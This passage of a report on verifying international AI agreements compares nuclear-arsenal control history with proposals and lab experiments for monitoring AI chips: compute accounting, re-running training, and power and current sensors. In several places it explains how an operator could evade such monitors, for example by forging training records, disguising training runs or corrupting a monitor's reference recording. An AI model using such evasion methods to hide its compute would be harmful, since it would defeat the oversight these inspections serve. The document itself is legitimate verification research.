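By either figure, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world on its soil, but it could not launch the missiles because the codes were in Moscow. Ukraine did have some of the kinds of control that lie between possessing missiles and being able to launch them.

| Kind of control | Ukraine's position in 1992–93 | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | Silos, airfields and weapons stood on its territory | Satellite images and Soviet treaty declarations |
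| Administrative control: pay, supplies, postings | Ukraine was taking this over | Government decisions and the units' own personnel |
| Veto over use | Ukraine had one on paper | Agreements among the former Soviet republics |
| Ability to launch | Moscow kept it | The location of the codes |

The Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan kept the right to veto the use of weapons on their soil until the weapons were dismantled. Ukraine's veto was recognised authority, but it would have stopped a launch only if the launch system had required Kyiv's consent or the crews had obeyed Kyiv when Moscow ordered them to fire.

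*Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine* quotes the historian Joseph Harahan, who found that leaders of the new states had agreed on the structure of joint armed forces but soon disagreed over what "operational" and "administrative" control meant. They also disagreed about who owned the bases, the silos and the weapons.

Ukraine's possession of strategic weapons without control over them was public almost from the start. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Ukraine initially announced that it intended to obtain operational control of the weapons, which suggests that it did not yet have it. Russian officers replied that any interference with the command systems would be a direct military threat to Russia. Both governments had reasons to bluff, but their statements agreed that Russia still had operational control.

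Some Ukrainian leaders saw Moscow's control of the weapons as a reason to give them up. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine’s Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime* explains that, even before independence, they considered the centrally commanded missiles an obstacle to breaking away from Moscow. By late 1992, however, members of parliament were arguing for at least temporary nuclear status, and some called on the government to seize operational control of the missiles, according to United24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace*.

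Whether Ukraine could have gained control of the nuclear weapons on its territory is still disputed. The German Marshall Fund's *Ukraine Was Right to Give Up its Nuclear Weapons* stresses that most of the weapons had coded locks, so only Moscow could trigger them. Harvard's Belfer Center agrees that Moscow kept operational control and that Ukraine lacked key parts of a weapons programme, but argues that Ukraine had the scientists and industry to develop the missing parts relatively quickly.

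These judgments are compatible, because one describes what Ukraine could do in 1992 and the other what it might have been able to do later. But a neighbour deciding how worried to be would draw different conclusions from them. Ukraine had built some of the missiles itself, but Mariana Budjeryn, who has written a history of its disarmament, told Arms Control Today that only Russia inherited a full nuclear fuel cycle and the plants to design and make warheads. If Ukraine had gained control of the existing warheads, it would still have had to maintain and eventually replace them, while Russia was threatening to treat interference as a military matter. United24 Media puts the cost of this work at more than a billion dollars a year.

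Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state in 1994 in return for security assurances, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control of the warheads are informed guesses, because it never carried out such a project. Nobody knows whom the missile crews, some of whom lived in Ukraine and were paid by it, would have obeyed in a crisis.

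### How each government found out

Outsiders learned most of what they knew about control from people. Germans informed on their own army, American officials walked round the alert aircraft, and politicians in Kyiv and Moscow argued in public. Documents also helped, especially the German army's training regulations and mobilisation plans. Technical facts mattered most where a lock or code physically limited what people could do, but the country that had designed the lock understood it much better than anyone else.

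The investigators also had unusual advantages. The Allies had just defeated Germany and had troops there, so they could demand access that a government is unlikely to grant a rival voluntarily. The congressional visitors were examining their own country's forces, but a general had still kept a State Department official out a few months earlier. In Ukraine, the two governments disclosed their positions because they were bargaining over the weapons. Inspectors under an AI agreement between rivals would probably have none of these advantages.

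These three cases were chosen because the count did not reveal who controlled the weapons, so they show that this can happen but not how often. To estimate how often, a researcher would have to pick inspected arsenals without knowing the outcome and then establish who controlled each one. It would be easy to overlook arsenals where the official chain of command was in charge, since they produced no scandal for historians to study, and arsenals where somebody else was in charge but nobody found out.

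## Design studies: accounting for AI chips and their work

An AI chip, unlike a missile, can record what it does. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed using such records to verify limits on AI training, and later designs build on his scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) briefly explains how the scheme works.

A model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip regularly takes a snapshot of the weights and computes its hash. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server the inspectors trust. The developer declares the training run, including its data and snapshots. Inspectors then compare the hashes from a sample of chips with the declaration. A hash that matches no declared snapshot would suggest the chip had been doing undeclared work.

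Cryptographers can in principle prove such a match without revealing anything about the model, but Shavit thought this would take too much computing for a large training run. He suggested instead that the two sides agree on a neutral group of computers to do the comparison. He left a provably secure and efficient version to future work.

### Four subgoals

Baker and colleagues published a much fuller design in July 2025 that covers finished models in use as well as training. They started from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations and divided each requirement in two, so an inspector has to establish four things.

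1. The declared work happened as declared. If the company in the example data center says that a certain chatbot produced certain answers, that model really did produce them.
2. The declared work was allowed. A developer might openly declare a model and hope nobody notices that it lacked a required approval.
3. The known data centers did no other large-scale work.
4. No large undeclared clusters exist, such as the 4,000 chips in the defence minister's basement.

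If all four are true, then nobody has broken the rules on a large scale, meaning with thousands of chips over several months. Inspectors can verify some rules with only part of the list. For a cap on how many chips a country owns, they need only the fourth subgoal, because the cap doesn't depend on what the chips do.

The declarations would include the weights, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore want software to examine them inside a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and operate the machines. The inspected party controls the room around them, searches people on their way out and limits how much information leaves, perhaps to a single pass-or-fail result. This is close to the filterability that Daley wants. If a fixed test proved too crude, human auditors could examine the material.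 Baker and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Ben Harack and others for the idea of physically isolating auditors who volunteer.

### Three ways to watch a chip

The first technical method uses security features inside the AI chip. Approved system software keeps traces of each job and signs them with a protected key. This gives inspectors the most direct view of the code and data, but they must rely on evidence from the inspected party's own hardware. Baker and colleagues doubt the security of current chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

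Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or between servers. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results, so the traffic reflects the computation. But to tap all of it, engineers would have to redesign some of the proprietary equipment that connects the chips. Taps placed further away would capture less, and inspectors can't read encrypted traffic without the key. Even with all the data, nobody yet knows how to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program.

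Analog sensors measure physical effects such as power use and temperature. Technicians could attach them to existing chips, and the sensors would work without access to the developer's code. They show roughly how hard a chip is working, but not which model it is working on. The next section covers how well these sensors have performed in laboratories.

Either kind of external device could contain a hidden transmitter or a hidden way to sabotage the data center. Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments approve a simple, published design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and keep the rest disconnected from the internet. Inspectors would read the devices on site, with the owner watching.

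### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check whether a declared training run took place by repeating small parts of it. They pick random pairs of consecutive model snapshots, rerun the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether this produces the later one. For a chatbot, they give the declared model a sample of the recorded questions and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

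Honest results may differ slightly between runs because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Baker and colleagues think developers could avoid this for finished models, with little overhead, by using whole-number arithmetic. For training, inspectors may have to allow for some variation.

Forgery is a harder problem because a re-run shows only that the declared program leads to the declared result. The inspector also needs to know that the developer could not have produced the declaration without doing the work. A dishonest developer could write a "training" program that copies finished weights hidden in the data, and the inspector's re-run would match. The developer could also join the records of two different runs. If only one of the declaration's 1,000 segments contained the join, checking 100 segments at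 random would find it with probability 0.10.

Inspectors have some partial defences. They can quickly test every segment for sudden jumps in the weights. They can require the initial weights and the order of the data to be random and outside the developer's influence, which makes it difficult to prepare a sequence that leads to a chosen result. They can also test whether each snapshot shows traces of the most recent training data, as a real one should. Baker and colleagues say that researchers have done only limited testing of these defences and may yet discover new attacks. A fixed random order also doesn't work for training methods in which the model generates its own data as it learns.

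### Balancing the books on 1,000 chips

Re-running samples tests the work a developer has declared. An inspector can look for undeclared work at a known site by drawing up a balance like the one for plutonium, measured in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The following example uses an invented site with 1,000 chips over 30 days.

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (1,000 chips × 720 hours) | 720,000 |
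| Idle, according to power meters | − 70,000 |
| Declared training run | − 400,000 |
| Declared chatbot use | − 200,000 |
| Unexplained | 50,000 |

The inspector works out the declared entries from the number of operations in each job:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the peak is 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour. If the training run used 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at 40 percent utilisation, it accounts for 400,000 chip-hours. If the chatbot used 1.44 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at 20 percent, it accounts for another 200,000.

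The unexplained 50,000 chip-hours may not be secret work. If the training run ran at 36 percent utilisation, it would have taken about 444,000 chip-hours, leaving only about 6,000 unexplained. At 45 percent, it would have taken about 356,000, leaving about 94,000. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job and the hardware, and inspectors have no simple way to deduce it from physical measurements.

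They therefore suggest assuming a high utilisation, so that a developer can't hide chip hours by being more efficient than the inspectors expect. An honest but inefficient developer would then show an unexplained remainder every month. One proposed remedy is for the inspectors to help it become more efficient, but a government guarding its chip expertise might not welcome that. Developers could also inflate the work they declare, for example by declaring nearly the same job twice or by padding a program with calculations that never ran, so inspectors would have to check the declarations for both.

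How much the remainder matters depends on the rule. At 40 percent utilisation, 50,000 chip-hours amount to 7.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of the 10<sup>26</sup> cap in this report's example, so an inspector could reasonably ignore it. But a cabinet of ten chips, like the one that chooses targets for the coastal missile battery, uses only 7,200 chip-hours when it runs for the whole month, so the remainder could hide almost seven of them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error.

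### Why the weakest subgoal matters most

A government planning to cheat needs only one way to get past the inspectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inspectors would detect a false declaration with probability 0.95, a forbidden but declared use with 0.90, undeclared work at a known site with 0.80 and a hidden cluster with 0.30. Like the thief in the enrichment plant example, the government will choose the option least likely to be detected. It will build the hidden cluster, and its chance of being caught will be 0.30. Raising the probability of detecting a false declaration to 0.99 would not change that.

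A second method aimed at hidden clusters would help more. If it works independently and has a 0.40 probability of detection, the combined probability rises to 1 − 0.70 × 0.60, or 0.58. Baker and colleagues propose six layers for this reason. Three are the technical methods above, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The layers may be less independent than this calculation requires, since a well-guarded project could keep both informants and inspectors away.

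The rule about the weakest subgoal also has exceptions. A government may take a riskier route if the safer one costs too much. It could also split a violation, doing half the work in unexplained hours at known sites and half in a hidden cluster, with each half too small to count as large-scale. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit to allow for this.

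The design studies' main technical proposal for countering hidden clusters is to follow a random sample of chips from factory to destruction, checking where each one is and who owns it. This would work better for new chips than for chips already sold, whose movements inspectors would have to reconstruct.

### Where other designs differ

An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A government can use five of them on its own: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three require access to data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The last two depend on chips that track their own location or report forbidden uses.

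The survey also describes ways to evade the methods a government can use on its own. A country could bury a data center and pump its heat into a lake, or put it inside a power station where its electricity use would not stand out. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement for the same reason. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

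Scher and Thiergart would also require a data center to show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. But they describe an option that needs less accounting. Engineers would link chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model jointly with other groups. Like the SALT II rule on Soviet tankers, this limits what the equipment can do, so inspectors don't need to ask how it will be used. It would not constrain a targeting model that fits on ten chips, because that model could run within one group.

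The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work towards AI much more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Under this agreement, the 50,000 unexplained chip-hours would matter because they would be enough for a run seven times the size that needs approval.

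The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common high-end chip, outside monitored sites. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned amount of computation but only 18 days to reach the amount that requires approval. So even under this very low limit, unmonitored chips could complete some runs that inspectors are supposed to see.

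Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. Chip records can't show what a researcher is thinking about, so the draft relies mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence for the research restrictions.

### What is ready to use

Ansari's review rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows some of those most relevant to a treaty.

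| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Site inspections, power metering of whole facilities, cloud billing records | Usable now |
| Chip registry, identity checks on customers, software that estimates a chip's location | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip, signed proof of what it ran, proof of training | Needs research and development |
| Training that starts only when several governments approve it cryptographically | Speculative |

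Most of the mechanisms inspectors could use now show where chips are and roughly how busy they are. Mechanisms for determining what the chips computed mostly still need research. Ansari cites one estimate that counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would then take four years to become widespread. On that estimate, if a full effort had begun in April 2026, inspectors could start relying on these counts sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

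A secure processor that sits beside each existing AI chip might be ready sooner. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari still classed devices of this kind as research.

Scher and colleagues nevertheless believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, because inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers develop the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that access can often substitute for technology. This is convincing for finding and counting chips, but less so for establishing what they compute, since Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need activity logs on the chips to catch a forbidden training run. This approach also requires the kind of access that, according to Coe and Vaynman,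 governments have most reason to refuse.

### Purpose as a technical rule

Baker and colleagues' design limits inspectors to checking rules that can be expressed as a measurable property of the models, data or code in large-scale use. Some rules about purpose pass this test, at least in part. The first three rows below adapt examples from their paper, and the last two apply the test to the example data center.

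| What a government wants | The rule in technical form | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous model goes into wide use | Every large model passes agreed tests before release | Dangers the tests don't measure |
| The rival trains no large models for weapons work | Training data for large models contains no weapons data | Small models and disguised data |
| The rival shares its best model | The answers come from the declared model, which outperforms the developer's others | What people do with the answers |
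| The ministry looks for ships in distress and does not pick targets | None, if both uses involve the same model, photographs and code | The whole distinction |
| An officer decides on each job | Each job carries the officer's digital signature | Whether she considered the request |

The weapons rule works best when the military task needs a very large model trained on distinctive material. But narrow military tasks may need only small models, which the design does not necessarily cover. A developer might also disguise the forbidden data. Baker and colleagues give the example of biological sequences encoded to look like something else.

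An agreement that forbade the model to produce target coordinates would be hard to apply to the ministry's ships, because a lifeboat crew needs the same position as a missile crew. The ministry could also send a permitted answer to a second computer that turns it into a firing instruction. To catch this, inspectors would have to trace the answer outside the data center and examine the weapon's software, which none of these designs is meant to do.

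Inspectors could still check whether the declared purpose is plausible. In Baker and colleagues' example, a big AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious. Using 3,000 chips day and night to find a handful of lost ships a year would also seem excessive. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses quantities similarly, and both checks are weak when the harmful use needs very little. Baker and colleagues list the plausibility check among the supplementary measures that a determined cheat could get around.

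Ansari also describes proposals that would require some cloud providers to record large customers' identity, real owners, key staff and stated purpose. That record would tie the 3,000 chips to the ministry and might name a responsible officer, but the ministry itself would supply the stated purpose.

### Who controls the chips

The design by Baker and colleagues includes some evidence about control. Organisations would have to declare which large clusters they own, and inspectors would check who owns sampled chips. But the declared owner's name may not reveal a shareholder who secretly directs the company.

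Applying their definition of a cluster nevertheless requires knowing who controls the chips, because chips in several places can count as one cluster only if a single entity controls them. Suppose eight companies each own 500 chips, and the defence ministry secretly directs all eight. The inspectors should treat these as one cluster of 4,000 chips. But a power meter or network tap at one site would give the same readings if the companies were separate and doing the same work. Coordinated traffic between the sites might raise suspicion, but a shared customer could also explain it. The inspectors would need contracts, company records or testimony to decide which chips to add together.

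The proposal that comes closest to governing command is also the least developed. Under this scheme, which Ansari rates as speculative, a large training run could begin only after every required party approved it with a cryptographic key. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. If the rival government held one of the keys and the lock was secure, no such run could start without its consent, so it would not need to find out who gives orders in the ministry. No prototype exists, and the designers have not settled what happens when one party fails to answer. A government might also object to giving its rival a veto over its AI projects.

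Even if a lock of this kind worked, it would apply when someone trains a model. The ministry's photograph model is already trained, so the ministry could keep running it without another signature. The draft superintelligence agreement would also let the ministry move a cabinet of ten H100s from the data center to the missile battery, because unmonitored sites may hold up to 16.

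## Laboratory measurements of what sensors can exclude

Designers of inspection regimes like power and current sensors because the readings do not pass through the inspected party's hardware or software. In 2026 several researchers tested how much an inspector could conclude from such readings if the chips' operator were trying to hide something. Their experiments concern only what computation ran, but an inspector who can't tell what the defence ministry's chips did has little hope of finding out who ordered it.

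### One energy reading, many totals

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so an electricity meter might seem to work like the odometer of a car. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that it works badly as one. Their model of a chip's power is

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is what the chip draws without computing anything, for instance through leakage current. The meter gives only the left side of the equation, and the operator controls most of the right side. Chips can do arithmetic with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and shorter numbers take less energy. Multiplying zeros also takes less energy because it switches fewer transistors. On the Nvidia A100, the AI chip that the researchers measured, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending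 on the combination of number length and values. A few high-energy operations can therefore produce the same reading as many low-energy ones.

The researchers express the remaining uncertainty as a number, β:

β = largest undeclared work the power reading cannot exclude / most work the chip could do in that time

β is the amount of hidden work that could go unnoticed, divided by the chip's capacity in the number format that the operator declared. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.

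For example, suppose an operator declares a 16-bit job that takes up 40 percent of an A100's capacity, or about 125 trillion operations a second. The researchers assume that an inspector can confirm the format and that the declared job really ran. Their measurements then give the power an honest operator might need:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work, at 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation | 137 W | 273 W |
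| Overhead | 60 W | 101 W |
| Total | 197 W | 374 W |

If the meter reads 374 watts, the declared work may have used all of it, or it may have used only 197 watts, leaving 177 watts for something else. If each hidden operation used 0.51 picojoules, the lowest energy the researchers assign to one, 177 watts would power about 347 trillion operations a second. The chip's 16-bit capacity is 312 trillion operations a second, so β is about 1.11. The same reading fits any total between 125 and 472 trillion operations a second.

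A lower power reading rules out more hidden work. At 250 watts, hidden work could use at most a third of the chip's capacity, and at 197 watts there could be none. It is hard to confirm that a chip declared idle is doing no work, because the overhead varies with what the chip was doing just before. A supposedly idle chip drawing 101 watts could be working at about a quarter of its capacity, so inspectors who balance chip-hours should not assume that chips declared idle did no work.

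### How large β is

Declared work provides cover for hidden work, but it also leaves less time on the chip for anything else. If h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, the A100 measurements give

β = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first expression is the limit set by energy. The second is the limit set by time, and it contains a 2 because the A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. β reaches its maximum of 1.16 at h = 0.42.

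That worst case is an upper bound, because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden operations can all use their minimum energy in the same run, which nobody has shown. It also uses the manufacturer's peak speeds, and with the speeds the team reached it would be 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues also compared pairs of real runs that did the same declared work and used the same total energy, but one run in each pair also did hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run might have needed. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The lower figure is firmer evidence because it was measured on a chip doing the work, though the test did not show that the hidden operations could train a useful model.

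The bound is lower when an inspector has more information or is willing to assume more. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector has or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| A power reading and a confirmed number format | 1.16 |
| A re-run of the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work that costs as much per operation as parts of a real language model | 0.071 |
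| A chip that stays loaded and warm throughout | 0.059 |

The bound in the second row holds only if inspectors know how fast the operator ran the chip, and they have no deployable way to find out. Without that information, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The inspector's own chip must also use almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. The researchers assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules. If the difference is 0.2, the figure they suggest for chips from different makers, the bound rises from 0.34 to about 0.54. The bound in the third row depends on an assumption about what the operator would want to hide. The team ran two versions of one block of a language model and found that both used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, five times as much as the lowest-energy case, but it did not show that all useful work uses that much.

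Suppose these shares held at the example data center with its 10,000 faster chips, though the researchers do not claim that they would. At a share of 0.41, a hidden training run could reach the cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 282 days. At 0.059, it would take more than five years, so a power meter would make the cap much harder to break. But 5.9 percent of the site's capacity equals 590 chips, and the software that chooses targets for the coastal missile battery needs only ten.

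### Recognising declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a chip did only the kinds of work its operator had declared. He clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a newer AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training models, running trained models (inference) or doing work unrelated to AI. In the experiment, the operator had declared idling and inference, and training was prohibited. Some training runs used one of five disguises.

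Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described the pattern of the current in each window with 25 numbers. Kimpson then fitted a one-class model, which learns from examples of a single category, here the declared work. His version repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to unusual windows, which can usually be separated from all the others in a few splits. He set the threshold so that 5 percent of windows in a second set of declared recordings would exceed it. The model needed no recordings of training runs, so an inspector using this method would not have to guess how an operator might disguise them.

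The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, disguised or not. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor over one day's recordings, with an alarm whenever three of five successive windows exceeded the threshold. In some of those recordings, the chip alternated between inference and training. The monitor detected all 188 complete training episodes with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds. For 47 of the episodes, an alarm was already on at the start, probably from the previous episode, so those detections are weaker evidence.

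During 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for only about 28 minutes. No alarm occurred during inference, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. If each chip in the example data center had its own monitor and each monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour.

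Earlier studies had trained classifiers on labelled examples of both permitted and prohibited work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 as it ran 17 language models and other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used chips' built-in counters to identify training with 98.2 percent accuracy on nine types of chip. Inspectors could trust these counters only if special hardware stopped the operator from faking their readings.

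Both classifiers did much worse on some disguises that were missing from their training examples. In the hardest cases, Rahman and Tajdari recognised only 43 percent, and Gargiulo and Kulp caught between 48 and 88 percent until they added a rule that looked for a particular trace of training. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of their classifier from the published data and tried them on his own recordings. One completely missed a hidden training run. The other caught it but also labelled as training every window in which the chip was reading users' prompts, which is a normal part of inference.

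### The reference recording

The one-class model avoids this problem only if it has good examples of everything the operator is allowed to do. Those examples must come from the operator's own chip, so the operator controls what the chip runs while the inspectors record the examples.

An incomplete reference recording may make a monitor useless in a way that inspectors would notice. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

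A corrupted recording is more dangerous. If prohibited training runs while the inspectors are recording, the model may learn to treat it as normal, or the threshold may be set too high. The monitor then misses hidden training and raises no extra alarms on declared work. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the recordings used to set the threshold included idling, but those used to fit the model did not. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

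Inspectors therefore can't treat a monitor that flags nothing as evidence that nothing is wrong. They can test the monitor by running some training themselves. The monitor that had missed every episode flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training, whereas a working one flagged all of it. But this test would miss some faults, because a monitor with a slightly corrupted reference still flagged ordinary training while missing a disguised run.

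Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording of the reference and spread it over several sessions. A reference taken from four minutes of one day's inference flagged 29 percent of honest inference from other days. He compares the reference to the template in some schemes for verifying nuclear warheads. In those schemes, inspectors compare each warhead with one they accept as genuine, and the hard part is showing that the template warhead is genuine.

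### Type and amount

A monitor catches nearly all hidden training, while a meter cannot exclude hidden work equal to 41 percent of a chip's capacity. These results are compatible because the two experiments used different parts of the signal. Kimpson's 25 numbers describe the pattern of the current, with its strength deliberately left out, while the calculation of β uses the total energy and not the pattern.

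Training has a recognisable pattern because each step ends with an update of the model's weights. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, most of the update's time probably goes to moving data in and out of memory, so the chip draws noticeably less current. This dip suggests that training is under way but does not show how many operations it involves.

| | Amount of work | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | One A100 for the main figures, with checks on others | One H200 |
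| Signal | Total energy, from the chip's own counter | Current in the supply cable, from an outside probe |
| Test work | Matrix multiplications and parts of a language model | Mainly one small model with 168 million parameters |
| What the inspector must trust | The meter, and that the declared job ran | The probe and the reference recording |
| What the operator may do | Choose number formats, data, clock speed and idle states | Run any software, though the tested disguises were not tuned to beat the monitor |

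The measurement an inspector needs depends on the rule. If an agreement allowed the ministry's 3,000 chips only to analyse photographs, checking the type of work would be enough to expose a training run. The agreement in the example instead allows training below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the declared work would include training. The monitor would treat a run as normal whether it stopped at half the cap or continued to twice the cap. To tell these apart, inspectors would need to bound the number of operations, which the power meter does poorly.

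An alarm about the type of work also does not prove a violation. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its updates, so no model learned anything. He suggests treating an alarm like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

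### From one chip to a data center

Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips, but neither experiment covered more than one chip at a time. Training would be easier to detect at a large site in one respect. Chips that train a model together compute for a moment and then exchange results, typically about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in step. The resulting swing in the site's power grows in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only by about the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, the swing would be 10,000 times as large as for one chip, and the fluctuations about 100 times as large.

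*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. Its detector follows the rhythm as it drifts, using a method borrowed from sonar. When the simulated operator did not try to hide, the detector found at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needed at least two readings a second, and with only one, detection fell to 33 percent. Of eight kinds of disguise, only one could hide a large share of the five-minute recordings. The most effective form of that disguise hid 13 percent of runs for a whole day. In a small experiment on a real chip, it required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model, but nobody knows whether the increase would be as great for a large model.

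A real site would also have complications that a single chip does not. In the simulation, one job used 90 percent of the computing power, but in the example data center a single meter would record the combined power use of the chatbot, the photograph analysis and any small training runs the agreement allows. Even if the detector found a training rhythm, it would not show which customer's job produced it or how large that job was. Some innocent loads, including large batches of inference and the chips' own power controls, have a similar rhythm. Operators may also install batteries to smooth their demand on the grid, and these could remove the rhythm before it reached the meter, so inspectors would need to measure closer to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the test with real chips and an external meter.

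No one has yet calculated β for the amount of work done by a whole facility. The operator could divide the declared work among the chips in many ways, each leaving a different amount of room for hidden work. An external meter would also include losses from power conversion and cooling, which the A100's own counter left out, and these losses would make β larger.

All these sensors have to be at the site where the work happens. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that training spread over many small sites could fall below the size at which proposed rules require monitoring, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

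### Who ordered the work, and why

Suppose engineers solved all of these problems, and sensors could prove that the ministry's 3,000 chips did nothing in March except analyse photographs. The rival's inspectors could then rule out a secret training run on those chips, including one the system administrator started without any officer's knowledge. But the current, like the usage log, would look the same whether the colonel or the administrator had started a photograph job, and none of the experiments tried to tell two such jobs apart.

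The sensors would reveal just as little about purpose. The ministry's search for ships in distress could process the same data as a search for targets, and the meter would then give the same reading for both. A chip's power does vary with the data it processes, and on the A100 changing only the values of the numbers changed the energy per operation by a factor of up to about 1.9.

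## Records of human approval, and how people approve

A defence ministry could record an officer's approval of a job, which a power meter can't detect, and let inspectors see the record. Several governments have promised that humans will stay in charge of certain military decisions, and such records are the most obvious way to check. What the records could prove depends partly on how the promises are worded and partly on how people respond to software recommendations.

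### What governments have promised

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. American and Chinese leaders have since reached two understandings that differ in scope.

| When and who | What stays with humans |
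|---|---|
| 2022: United States, Britain and France | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2026: Donald Trump and Xi, as Scott Bessent described it | Involvement in military decisions made by AI, or at least in major operations |
| November 2026: Xi, as Chinese state media reported | Control of AI in general |

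The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise much broader than the 2024 one, because it covers the information a president receives from sensors and analysts before deciding. If the president received a missile warning produced by software alone, the three governments would arguably have broken their promise, even if he then decided for himself what to do. Biden and Xi affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). That statement would permit the warning software, though the two leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI.

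Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the 2022 paper does not mention AI. The paper presents human control as long-standing policy. The US State Department included the same commitment in a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired American general, writes that the international consensus covers principle but not yet practice.

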